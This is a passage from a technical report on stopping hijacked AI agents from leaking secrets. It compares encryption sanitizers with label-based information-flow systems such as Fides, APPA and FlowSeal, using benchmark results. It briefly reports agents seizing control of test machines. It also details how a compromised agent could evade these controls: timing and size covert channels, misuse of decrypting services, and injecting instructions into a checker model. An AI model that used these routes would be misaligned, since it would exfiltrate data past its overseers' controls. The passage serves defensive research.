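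**A decrypting service** would let the agent read messages without having the key x. The agent could still read everything its role allows, but it couldn't give x to an accomplice, and the company could end its access at any time. The service should fetch messages from the sanitizer's public board itself. If it accepts any pair of elements from the agent, the agent can submit the c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> of an unsanitized ciphertext. The service then computes c<sub>1</sub>/c<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup>, as it does for every message, and returns g<sup>α</sup>, a key for writing that the agent was never supposed to have.

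**Secure hardware** keeps a key inside a chip that uses it but never outputs it. This helps if an agent gains full control of the computer, as some of OpenAI's agents did on test machines. But the chip must perform the complete encryption or decryption. If it only raises elements to the power x, the agent can ask for c<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup> and do the division itself. Unless the chip checks for some further approval, it will also process requests from an agent that has taken over the computer just as it would those from honest software.

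**Several sanitizers** can reduce the damage when one leaks its secret. If two machines sanitize messages jointly, the authority could split α<sub>3</sub> = 9 into 4 and 5 and give one number to each. A thief who copies only the 4 learns nothing about α<sub>3</sub>. The machines then have to cooperate on every message without revealing their numbers to each other, which would probably slow them down.

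Chaining sanitizers takes care in the basic scheme, because the first uses up the pass and leaves the next nothing to check. The authority could choose a separate secret for each sanitizer, and the sender could include a pass for each. With two sanitizers, this takes six elements per role instead of four. Someone who stole only the first sanitizer's secret could get a message past that sanitizer, but the next would turn it into noise. This design is a derivation and would need a proof. It doesn't protect against a thief who also reads the first sanitizer's incoming messages, since those contain both passes.

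Neither arrangement helps if the agent steals an encryption key from a public-level sender. That key produces valid passes, and every sanitizer accepts them.

**Short-lived keys** limit how long a theft matters. If the authority replaces every α each hour and the sanitizer switches at the same time, a stolen α will produce only noise within an hour. At the earlier estimate of 0.4 seconds for the sanitizer to process 10 kB of text, an agent with a stolen α could still send out the salary list almost immediately. Replacing the decryption keys each hour also means that a stolen x opens only one hour's messages.

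In the pairing schemes, the authority has to change its own signing key each time it issues new keys, so that the sanitizer stops accepting the old encryption keys. Otherwise, the authority's signature on an old key remains valid. An honest reader will delete the old decryption key, but an accomplice will keep it and wait for messages.

Renewal can also defeat its purpose if the agent gets new keys automatically, because a hijacked agent will get them too. It would be better to send renewed keys to the encrypting service, and only after the authority has checked each session's level. Frequent renewal makes a stolen ordinary key less useful, but the authority would have to be online all the time. That leaves the master key more exposed than it would be if the authority issued keys once a year and spent most of the year switched off in a safe.

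## What can still leave through permitted messages, timing and size

If every key stays with its intended holder, an intern with public clearance can't read anything a hijacked agent with secret clearance writes, because the two have no matching pair of keys. But the agent can still leak secrets without breaking ACE's rules. It can signal the intern through the fact that the sanitizer has published something, and it can put any content in messages to colleagues its role allows it to reach.

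### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data and be sure that it didn't pass the data to the program's owner. The program could simply write the data to a file the owner can read, but other leaks are harder to spot. The owner receives a copy of the customer's bill, so the program can encode data in the amount. If the computer won't let one program write to a file while another is reading it, the program can signal by opening and closing a file while the owner's program keeps trying to write to it. The program can also vary how hard it works the computer, and any other program running at the same time can measure the slowdown. Lampson points out that even a tiny slowdown is enough, because a suitable code can correct the errors, although the data then leaks more slowly.

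Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel because the program has a proper reason to use it, and the slowdown a covert channel because nobody meant it to carry information. For agents, the most important covert channels are timing channels. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* defines these as passing information by when something happens rather than what happens.

Lampson proposed letting the customer decide what goes into every such channel and having the operating system enforce the decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. This can add a lot of overhead, so Lampson also suggested just limiting how much the channels can carry if the customer can accept a small leak. For example, a standard form of bill might leave room for only "a few bits or tens of bits".

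An ACE sanitizer replaces the agent's random choices in the ciphertext with its own. It doesn't change the words of a permitted message, which can carry hidden information, like the bill that a service uses to leak a customer's data in Lampson's example. It also doesn't control the timing or size of messages unless the company adds further rules.

### What a forbidden reader can still see

Under the no-write rule, the intern can't tell the agent's sanitized ciphertext from an encryption of a random message. But in the no-write game, the adversary gets exactly one ciphertext back whichever way the coin falls, so the game doesn't cover whether or when the agent sends anything. In the basic scheme, it doesn't cover length either, because one ciphertext holds one group element and a longer text needs several. The sanitizer can't avoid learning the time and length of each message, and it publishes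 its output where everyone can see it, so the intern learns them too.

The agent could send the intern one bit a minute if they agree that a message in a given minute means 1 and silence means 0. If the intern can see the time of publication to a tenth of a second, the agent can choose among 600 moments in each minute, which conveys log<sub>2</sub> 600, or about 9.2 bits. The message's length can convey another 8.3 bits, because a text of up to 10 kB fills between 1 and 323 group elements. One message a minute could therefore carry about 17 bits to someone who can't decrypt any of it.

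Other people's traffic adds ordinary noise to the signal, because the sanitizer doesn't show who sent each ciphertext and the intern has to guess which ones came from the agent. Lampson's remark about the slowdown applies here too, so the traffic of a busy company slows the signal but doesn't remove it.

### Rejected ciphertexts

Some sanitizers can also reject a message, for example when a proof fails. An adversary could then always win the no-write game by submitting an invalid ciphertext, so Fuchsbauer and colleagues added the condition that the sanitizer must accept the ciphertext.

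They argue that the condition is a minor restriction, since the adversary already knows whether its ciphertext is well formed. In their schemes the sanitizer has no secrets, so anyone can run its check in advance. This argument holds for the adversary in the game, which is a single program. In a real leak, the agent knows that it has sent a malformed ciphertext, but the intern finds out only when the sanitizer rejects it. The rejection therefore gives the intern one bit of information that the definition does not count.

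How much this matters depends on what the sanitizer does next. If it silently drops the message, the intern sees the same thing as when the agent sends nothing, so the agent gains no new signal. If it posts an error notice, the agent can choose between a message, an error and silence, which can convey log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits, instead of one.

The safest course is to publish a random ciphertext instead, as the 2016 schemes do. The intern then can't distinguish nonsense from any other message that the policy forbids. In the ElGamal-based schemes, the sanitizer can pick random group elements, because sanitized ciphertexts look random to anyone who can't decrypt them. The sanitizer should take as long to do this as to process a genuine message, or the timing will reveal the rejection. An honest sender whose message was damaged on the way also gets no warning, so important messages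 would need a confirmation from the recipient.

The repaired 2017 scheme, which blocks copies of earlier ciphertexts, needs the same treatment because an agent can trigger a block at any time by resending one of its own ciphertexts.

Kim and Wu left the acceptance condition out of their definition, which leaves a gap in their proof. The proof turns one side of the no-write game into the other through seven small changes, each of which is supposed to be unnoticeable to the adversary. Until the sixth change, the challenger rejects nonsense, but afterwards it always answers with a ciphertext. An adversary that had submitted nonsense would notice the difference, so this step appears to fail.

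Adding the condition would probably repair the proof, but it wouldn't remove the signal. The function F in the sanitizer's key can remove it by encrypting a random message under an unreadable role, but only if F runs. When an agent sends a string that isn't a ciphertext, F produces no output, so the sanitizer would have to encrypt a random message itself. It can do this because anyone can encrypt with the public parameters of the predicate encryption.

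### When the policy allows the message

The no-write rule gives no protection between an agent and a reader it may write to. The agent can put any secret in the text. A company may guard against this by keeping a log of the text, having someone approve it, or allowing only certain replies, but the agent could then send an approved text and hide something else in the way it encrypts it.

A property called strong sanitization rules out the attack with a leaked ciphertext. It is defined by a game in which an adversary submits two ciphertexts, the sanitizer processes one at random, and the adversary guesses which. The adversary may hold keys that decrypt both, provided that each of its keys gives the same message for both. If it can't do noticeably better than chance, a reader learns only the message from a sanitized ciphertext. The weaker version of the property covers only readers who can't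 decrypt either ciphertext.

For one sender and one receiver, the 2016 scheme seems to have the strong property. With a genuine pass, the sanitizer publishes (g<sup>R</sup>, m·h<sup>R</sup>), where R is uniformly random regardless of what the agent did, so the pair's distribution depends only on m.

Schemes that give each role several keys can leak information through which key opens a message. In the example with eight clearance levels, a reader at level 011 has the decryption keys "011" and "1". The key "1" opens messages from level 101, and the key "011" opens messages from level 011. An agent that holds the encryption keys for both levels can send the same text from either one, and its choice gives the reader one extra bit. The repaired scheme has this weakness too, as its designers acknowledge. A company can avoid it by giving each session the encryption key for only one role.

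Without protection of this kind, reading every message isn't enough to prevent secret communication. In *How to Subvert Backdoored Encryption*, Horel, Park and colleagues (2018) proved under standard assumptions that two people who have never met can communicate secretly and undetectably even if an authority dictates their encryption scheme and can decrypt everything they send.

With strong sanitization, a log of the decrypted texts and their times is a complete record of what the agent told its permitted readers. Someone checking the log may still not understand everything in it, because the agent chose the words and can use its choice between harmless phrases to signal a reader who knows the code.

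### Reverse firewalls

Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz proposed a related tool in 2015, the cryptographic reverse firewall. It protects users from their own computer, rather than the computer from the network, in case someone has tampered with the computer's encryption software. It sits between the computer and the network and re-randomises outgoing messages so the software can't leak a key through its random choices. Like a sanitizer, it doesn't need to know the user's secrets.

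Both Damgård and colleagues and Kim and Wu mention this work as related to their own. The main difference is that a reverse firewall has no policy about who may write to whom. If a hijacked agent properly encrypts the salary list for an outside accomplice, the firewall re-randomises the ciphertext and delivers it, and the accomplice can read the list. Some of the guarantees also assume that the corrupted software still does its visible job correctly, which is reasonable for a tampered encryption library but not for an agent that could send anything.

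In return, recipients don't need special keys from a central authority, but their protocol must tolerate changes made in transit. TLS 1.3, the usual protocol for web traffic, doesn't. If a firewall replaced the 32 random bytes sent at the start of a connection, the client and server would have different records of the handshake, and the connection would fail. The gateway in an ACE system avoids this problem for web requests by opening the connection itself, so the agent never chooses those bytes.

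A reverse firewall might still suit a company that uses ordinary software checks to decide where an agent may write, but worries that the agent could hide signals in its ciphertexts. Like a sanitizer, it wouldn't limit what the agent can say in the text or when it can send it.

### A budget in bits

Since some information will always get out, a company can follow Lampson's cheaper suggestion and calculate the most that an agent could leak. If the agent sends n messages and each can be any of N allowed texts, there are N<sup>n</sup> possible sequences. A reader can't learn more from the sequence than which of them the agent picked, so

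bits out ≤ n·log<sub>2</sub> N + timing.

The timing term covers everything the reader can learn from when messages arrive and how many there are. It is easy to calculate if time is divided into slots with room for one message each. In each slot the agent can send one of N messages or stay silent, which gives it N + 1 options, so over T slots it can leak at most T·log<sub>2</sub>(N + 1) bits.

An agent that may only choose from a list of 16 replies can send log<sub>2</sub> 16 = 4 bits per message, so it needs 64 messages to leak a 256-bit secret, the size of a typical encryption key. If it may write freely, a single message of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits, enough for 31 such secrets. A message that has to pass as natural English holds less. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries about 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter, so 1,000 letters would have room for two to five secrets.

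The following table compares these with the signals that a forbidden reader can see, if the agent makes one choice a minute:

| What the agent varies | Who can see it | Bits per minute | Time for 256 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| sending or silence | anyone watching the traffic | 1 | 4 h 16 min |
| sending, silence or a visible error | anyone watching the traffic | 1.6 | 2 h 42 min |
| length, up to 10 kB | anyone watching the traffic | 8.3 | 31 min |
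| moment of sending, to 0.1 s | anyone watching the traffic | 9.2 | 28 min |
| one of 16 replies | permitted readers | 4 | 1 h 4 min |
| free text of 1,000 bytes | permitted readers | 8,000 | one message |

An agent that is limited to a list of 16 replies but can choose when to send them can leak more than twice as much through the timing as through its choice of reply.

These figures are upper limits. A hijacked agent that wants to avoid notice has to give replies that fit the question. If only two of the 16 replies fit each time, it can send one bit per message and needs 256 messages instead of 64. But the company has to count every session that knows the secret, because ten sessions can each send part of it.

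The same calculation applies to web requests. OpenAI's rule lets an agent automatically load only addresses that a crawler has already found. An attacker who runs a site with a million such pages can still see which one the agent loads. Each load reveals about 20 bits, so thirteen would be enough to leak the key.

A budget protects long secrets much better than short ones. An agent can leak a 16-digit card number in only 14 replies from the list, and no practical budget can stop it from leaking a single bit, such as whether the company is about to be sold.

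For keys and passwords, the company can also change the secret before the agent has finished leaking it. Suppose the company replaces a 256-bit key every hour. If the agent can only choose each minute whether to send a message, it can leak at most 60 bits in that hour, which leaves its accomplice with 2<sup>196</sup> possibilities, far too many to try. If it can choose one of 16 replies each minute, it can leak 240 bits, leaving only 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possibilities. In that case the company should replace the key every half hour, which leaves 136 bits unknown.

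### Fixed sizes, fixed times and dummy messages

The length signal is the easiest to remove. The company picks one size, say 10 kB, and senders pad shorter messages to that size. The stronger 2017 definition in effect requires this, because a ciphertext must hide the message's length, which is possible only if messages have a maximum length. A hijacked agent won't pad its messages voluntarily, so the sanitizer has to enforce the rule. It can do so without reading the messages, by replacing anything of the wrong size with random elements of the right size.

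Padding is wasteful when most messages are short. A 500-byte status report would be padded to twenty times its size before encryption. Allowing three sizes, such as 1, 10 and 100 kB, would waste less and still limit what the agent can signal by its choice of size to log<sub>2</sub> 3, or 1.6 bits, per message instead of 8.3.

The sanitizer can reduce leaks through timing by holding messages and publishing them only on the minute. The agent can then choose only whether to send a message, rather than which of 600 moments to send it at. This delays messages by half a minute on average and adds no extra data.

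Removing the last bit requires dummy messages. Every minute, the sanitizer publishes one ciphertext for each session, making one up if the session hasn't sent anything. In the scheme by Damgård and colleagues, the sanitizer needs no key for this, because a sanitized message from role 0 is two random group elements per block, which the sanitizer can pick directly. Under the DDH assumption, the intern can't tell a dummy from a real message that the intern has no right to read.

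The session's own software could also send dummy messages so that the sanitizer couldn't tell when the session is active. But a hijacked agent could switch that software off, so the sanitizer still has to fill the gaps. It also has to replace rejected messages instead of dropping them, because a dropped message would leave a gap in the fixed schedule that everyone can see.

Each session also needs its own slot. If all sessions share one queue, an agent can flood it to delay other people's messages, and the intern can read a signal from the delays. This is the same kind of channel as Lampson's slowdown. The number of sessions should also stay fixed, because an agent that can start helpers could otherwise signal by how many it starts.

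With fixed sizes, a fixed schedule and dummies, the published traffic looks the same to the intern whatever the agent does, as long as the sanitizer keeps to its schedule. But permitted readers can tell a dummy from a real message because the dummy decrypts to noise, so the agent can still signal to them by staying silent. With the list of 16 replies plus silence, the agent can send them log<sub>2</sub> 17, or about 4.1 bits, per slot.

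The amount of data published depends mostly on how often the slots come. With the basic scheme, three roles and texts of 10 kB, the sanitizer publishes about 64 kB per slot. At one slot a minute, this is 92 MB a day for each session, or 92 GB for a thousand sessions, even when they have little to send. Readers would have to download the blocks for their role, about a third of the total, but they could decrypt the first element of each message and skip the rest if it was noise.

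The delay will probably bother people more than the amount of data. An agent often needs the answer to one tool call before it can decide on the next. If twenty calls in a row each have to wait for a new minute, the task takes at least twenty minutes, which is fine for a nightly report but too slow for a customer waiting in a chat. One slot a second would solve this, but it would send sixty times as much data, about 5.5 GB a day per session. The intern would learn nothing more, but the agent would have sixty times as many chances to signal to permitted readers. With a separate limit on real messages to those readers, say 20 an hour, the agent could convey only about 80 bits an hour through its choice from a list of 16 replies. But its choice of which 20 of the 3,600 slots in an hour to use could convey another 175 bits, so the company would also have to make the slots for those readers less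 frequent.

When readers can decrypt the messages, the company can reduce the leak only by allowing the agent fewer possible messages or fewer chances to send them. Under Lampson's full remedy, someone else would decide every word and when it is sent, but then there would be little reason to use an agent.

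## Tracking data labels in software instead

Agent security researchers have mostly used information-flow control instead of cryptography. Software outside the model labels everything the agent reads, works out a label for everything it writes, and checks that label against the recipient before anything goes out. Like an ordinary proxy, this software can read the policy and the traffic, but it also tracks where the data came from.

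### How labels combine

A label can list who may read a piece of data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes such labels for Fides, a system from Microsoft. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. A second label lists who could have written the data. For a text that draws on both documents, this label lists everyone who could have written either one, because any of them could have planted an instruction.

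For the support agent from the earlier example, the first kind of label would change like this:

| What the session has read so far | Who may receive what it writes |
|---|---|
| a public web page | everyone |
| customer 17's record as well | cleared staff, customer 17 |
| customer 18's record as well | cleared staff |

After reading the first record, the session can still answer customer 17, and nobody had to create a role for that customer. After it also reads the second, it can't answer either customer, even to give the opening hours.

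The last step is strict because a language model computes every word of its output from its whole context. In an ordinary program, software can follow which values go into a calculation, but nobody can reliably tell which of a model's words depend on the record. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open problem and concludes that, for now, the output has to carry the labels of all the inputs.

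Some researchers are trying to relax this rule. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for the messages that influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone, so the new answer needs only their labels. *GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly each token (a word or part of a word) influenced each later one, and uses another language model to judge whether the influence is harmful. Estimates like these would let agents do more, but an attacker who hijacks an agent has good reason to make its output look unrelated to the secret.

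### CaMeL and Fides

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and Fides, keep restricted data out of the main model's context so that the context's label doesn't change. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), both use a pattern with two language models, which Willison proposed in 2023. In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, the main model turns the user's request into a small program before it receives any untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads that text when the program needs it. Text that arrives later can't change the program's steps.

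In Fides, the main model still chooses its steps as it goes. Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails, to be sent to a colleague:

1. The main model calls the email tool. Strangers wrote the emails, so Fides stores them in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. The main model asks the second model to summarise the variable. Fides stores the summary in another variable, which gets the emails' label.
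3. The main model calls the messaging tool with the name of the second variable. Ordinary code checks the labels against the policy, fills in the text and sends it.

A prompt injection in one of the emails can spoil the summary, but it can't choose the recipient.

Sometimes the main model's task depends on a fact about the hidden text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. Fides can restrict the second model's reply to yes or no and record this restriction in the label. A company can then accept the one-bit answer in cases where it would refuse free text.

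Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks and 36 attacker goals in a simulated office, travel agency, bank and Slack workspace. Without label checks, an ordinary agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 injected tasks. With the checks on, neither it nor Fides carried out any. But the checks also blocked legitimate work, cutting the ordinary agent's average completion rate without attacks from about 84 to 42 per cent across the four environments. Fides completed 50 per cent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides's lead grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

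These results come from favourable conditions. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked every field where the test set plants an attack as untrusted. No company could do this in advance. The attacks are also out of date. *APPA* reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, without any defence, resisted all of them in 160 runs, whereas GPT-4o had complied 31 per cent of the time.

Fides also gives a weaker guarantee than noninterference. It stops the agent from copying secrets directly to unauthorized readers, but those readers can still infer information from the agent's choice of actions, such as which web pages it opens. Costa and colleagues accept this because full noninterference would forbid nearly every public action after the agent reads a secret.

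*SPA* (2026) is stricter. It checks a complete plan before running it, and every step that depends on a condition takes on the condition's label. A web search that happens only if the record mentions a recall therefore counts as secret, even if the query itself is harmless. An agent architecture called ACE, which is unrelated to Access Control Encryption, also checks plans before running them.

### APPA, step by step

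Fides stops a forbidden call but leaves the agent to find another way to finish its task. APPA, from 2026, also tells the agent which ways remain. Its label combines a list of permitted readers with a level of trust. Suppose an agent should read an internal customer ticket and then file a public bug report on GitHub:

1. The agent proposes to fetch the ticket. APPA works out the label the session would have afterwards, and finds that the permitted readers would shrink from everyone to internal staff.
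2. APPA holds the call until the agent either accepts the smaller list or chooses another route.
3. The agent opens a branch, a temporary copy of the session that starts with the same label. The branch fetches the ticket, and APPA checks the actual result before the model sees it, in case the tool returned something its description didn't mention.
4. The branch returns a few values in a form the main session fixed beforehand, such as the faulty component and a severity from a list. APPA discards the rest of the branch.
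5. The main session, which never saw the ticket, files the public report.

The company must decide beforehand that those values can be made public. A severity chosen from a list of four can reveal two bits of information about anything in the ticket, and a hijacked branch can choose a false severity.

If the agent accepts the smaller list in step 2 instead, it can't file the report, and later reads won't help because reading can only shorten the list. To file the report, it needs either an approval for that exact call or a registered program that removes the confidential parts. An approval doesn't change the session's label, so the next public message needs another approval.

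*APPA* reports results on two test sets, with three models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. AgentThreatBench has 24 tasks that test for poisoned memory, hijacking and data theft. Bench-Corp, which APPA's developers wrote themselves, has 20 office tasks in mock systems for personnel, finance, email and so on. In half of the runs, the agents' instructions encouraged them to take shortcuts and obey commands they found in the data. The table pools all the runs:

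| Test set | Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench (720 runs each) | unprotected | 90% | 33% |
| | Fides, label checks only | 66% | 14% |
| | Fides, with hidden variables | 47% | 9% |
| | APPA | 71% | 0% |
| Bench-Corp (600 runs each) | unprotected | 91% | 33% |
| | Fides, label checks only | 41% | 32% |
| | Fides, with hidden variables | 41% | 31% |
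| | APPA | 89% | 0% |

Fides showed almost no protection on Bench-Corp, mostly because the policies APPA's developers wrote for it don't express several rules that the benchmark tests, such as sending something only once or only after an approval. The comparison with unprotected agents is more informative. APPA stopped every attack on Bench-Corp, while the share of tasks completed fell by about two percentage points. That completion rate depended mostly on the alternative routes. With Luna, APPA completed 88 per cent of the tasks, but only 56.5 per cent without branches and 35 per cent when it no longer offered the agent ways around a refusal.

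The 1,320 protected runs repeat just 44 tasks, so they can't rule out other kinds of attack. The tests also assume that every tool's description is accurate, and they leave out timing channels.

### Leaks without an injection

A stranger can also get data out of an agent by asking for it in the right way. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tried three such requests on an agent whose prompt told it to obtain consent before sharing private data:

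- **Shared work:** the attacker asks the agent to fill in its part of a joint document.
- **Cleaning up:** the attacker lists true and invented facts about someone and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The facts that remain are the true ones.
- **Two channels:** an email asks the agent only to reply "completed", while a shared page asks it to write down the details.

FlowSeal, a defence by Shim and colleagues, labels each private record with its owner. Whenever the agent tries to write or share something, code outside the model checks the recipient. If the recipient is unknown, a second language model compares the text with the protected records and returns "safe" or "blocked". Shim and colleagues prove that this design satisfies a form of no write-down unless the second model wrongly returns "safe".

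| Request | Private items leaked, prompt only | Private items leaked, FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| shared work | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| cleaning up | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

These figures come from 105 scenarios in simulated apps, each run three times. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, 34.7 per cent of the items got past another prompt-based defence when the clean-up request was used, and none got past FlowSeal.

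FlowSeal depends heavily on the second model. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that always answers "safe", the leak rate for the shared-work request was 24.9 per cent. With a rule that always answers "blocked", the leak rate was 1.3 per cent, but the agent completed none of its harmless tasks, compared with 72.4 per cent normally. FlowSeal also often failed to share data when it should have. After the data's owner had agreed to consent if asked, it delivered 32.7 per cent of the requested items, while the prompt-based defences delivered 61 to 86 per cent.

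FlowSeal's tests exclude prompt injection and assume the agent is loyal. A hijacked agent could include instructions to the second model in its outgoing text, or split a secret across several messages that each look safe. Shim and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but the tests measure neither. Shim and colleagues also say that Fides leaves enforcement to the language model, whereas Costa and colleagues describe a check in ordinary code.

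Other systems give language models less control over declassification. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model may point out evidence for a release but can't authorise it. *Agent libOS* uses a model's judgement only to block a release or refer it to someone else. This seems safer when the agent may be hijacked, since a model that can only block or refer a release can't let anything out by mistake.

### Label creep

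If nobody ever lowers a label, more and more of the system's work becomes secret, which researchers call label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates label creep in groups of agents that share a task. Most of the simulations used 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, some of which returned secret data. An agent that received secret data, from a tool or from another agent, stayed secret until the end of the task. The simulations measured the share of tool calls that involved the secret label.

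The result depended on how the agents were connected. With five agents and four secret tool calls, routing all messages through a central coordinator raised the share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct connections, and a ring raised it by about 3. The coordinator is labeled secret once it forwards something secret, and it can then pass that label to agents that didn't need the data.

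Using more agents also helped, because each kept its own context, but it created more connections to monitor. Five agents that can all write to each other have 10 connections, while 20 agents have 190. Giving the secret tools to a few specialised agents reduced the share further.

Secrets still spread from one step to the next in all of these arrangements, even when agents had exactly the connections the task required. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a safe form of declassification.

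The simulation didn't run any language models, so it can't show how often real agents would fail. It also counts every tool call that involves the secret label as a loss, although many would be allowed, such as a secret-level agent writing to a secret-level database. The figures are probably too pessimistic for a company whose agents mostly work internally.

A company can also reduce label creep by giving agents less to read. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) moves the check into the database, which can apply rules to individual rows. A rule might let an agent see totals over many customers' receipts but never a single customer's. On five database systems, the checks added almost no running time. But they cover only one query at a time, so they can't track what the agent does with the answer.

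### Labels compared with ACE

| | Label tracking | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| What decides whether a message may go out | the labels of the data behind it | the role whose key the sender uses |
| What the company has to trust | the checking software, the labels and the tools' descriptions | the key authority, the custody of the keys and, for the no-write rule, the sanitizer |
| What an attacker gains by taking over the checking software | can read and release whatever passes through it | can let forbidden messages through, but can't read properly encrypted ones |
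| How to make an exception | approve one call, remove the secret parts, or allow a very short answer | issue a key for another role, possibly with a rule on content |

Once a model has read a secret, conservative label tracking treats all its output as secret, much as ACE does with a session in the secret role. Unlike ACE, label tracking can change a label as soon as the agent reads something, without a new key or session. It also lets one session handle values with different labels, as long as the model doesn't see those values.

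Both approaches fail if the agent has another way to send data out, but they differ in how much they trust the model. APPA assumes that the model may propose anything. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* trusts the model that makes the plan, and allows an outgoing message if the recipient may read the data or if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision to send it. This policy prevents an attacker from triggering a leak through a prompt injection, but the agent could still send the salary list to the wrong person, by mistake or deliberately. ACE's no-write rule applies regardless of the sender's intentions.

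**Compromise.** Software can't enforce access rules once an attacker controls the machine it runs on, which *Cryptographic Enforcement of Information Flow Policies without Public Information* (2014) gives as a general reason for using cryptography. A label tracker is an attractive target because, unlike a sanitizer, it handles all the data in readable form. Several organisations can also chain their sanitizers.

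Labels are clearly better than ACE at handling exceptions. An approval in APPA covers a single message, whereas a new key in basic ACE works for any text until someone withdraws it. Kim and Wu's content rules would limit which text the key works for.

### Letting labels choose the key

The two approaches could work together, with labels determining who may receive each message and ACE limiting the damage if an organisation's label tracker failed. No published system seems to do this, so the following design is this report's own.

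Label tracking fits the basic scheme of Damgård and colleagues well, because a sender there has a separate secret α<sub>j</sub> for each role it may write to. An encrypting service that the agent can't access could hold these secrets and look up the session's label before each message. It would fill in a genuine block for every reader on the label, and random elements for everyone else.

In the three-hospital example, the key authority would give Hospital A's service the secrets for A's own systems and the joint referral desk, but not those for staff at B or C.

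| What the session has read | Readers on the label | Block for A's systems | Block for the desk | Blocks for staff at B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a referral letter | A, desk | genuine | genuine | random |
| a psychiatric note | A | genuine | random | random |
| the same note, wrongly labelled public | everyone | genuine | genuine | random |

In the last row, A's tracker has made a mistake, so the note reaches the desk when it shouldn't. It still can't reach the staff at B and C, because A's service has no secrets for them. The labels make finer distinctions than the keys, but the keys limit who can receive the note even if something at A fails.

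This arrangement also avoids creating a role for every label. Ten readers can form 1,023 different lists, but each ciphertext needs only ten blocks. The sanitizers can't tell which list the service used.

The label would have to travel inside the encrypted message so that the desk's software could read it and handle the text accordingly. The desk would have to trust A's label, so if A's tracker wrongly marked the note as public, the desk might pass it on to anyone the desk is allowed to write to, including staff at B. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes the general problem that a limit on who may receive data must still apply to the agents and tools that handle the data later. ACE can limit the desk's keys as well, but a referral desk has to be able to write to the hospitals to be of much use.

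There is some evidence that a system can safely use labels to choose keys. Waye, Buiras and colleagues built Clio, a system for programs that keep data on an untrusted server, and described it in *Cryptographically Secure Information Flow Control on Key-Value Stores* (2017). Clio tracks the label of everything a program has read. When the program stores something, Clio uses the label to choose the keys for encrypting and signing it, and the program never has access to those keys.

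Waye and colleagues prove that an attacker can't forge signed data or learn information the labels forbid it to see, even if the attacker writes the program, watches everything that passes between Clio and the server, and alters the stored data. They had to develop a new kind of proof because an attacker who can't see a key may still get the trusted software to use it harmfully. A hijacked agent could try the same with the encrypting service, since the agent chooses what the service encrypts and when.

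Clio and the scheme in *Cryptographic Enforcement of Information Flow Policies without Public Information via Tree Partitions* (2016) both predate AI agents and use keys to control who can read stored data. The 2016 scheme derives each user's decryption keys from a security label. Neither system has a sanitizer, so neither restricts what people can send.

*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) comes closer to addressing the part about several organisations. It proposes that the network verify where a message came from and that the receiving agent's software pass this information along as a label. However, it uses ordinary authentication, which doesn't stop two dishonest parties from communicating.

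The combined design would therefore need its own proof and tests. A good first test would connect agents at two organisations and break the label tracker at one of them. The test sets used for Fides, APPA and FlowSeal all assume that the tracker works.
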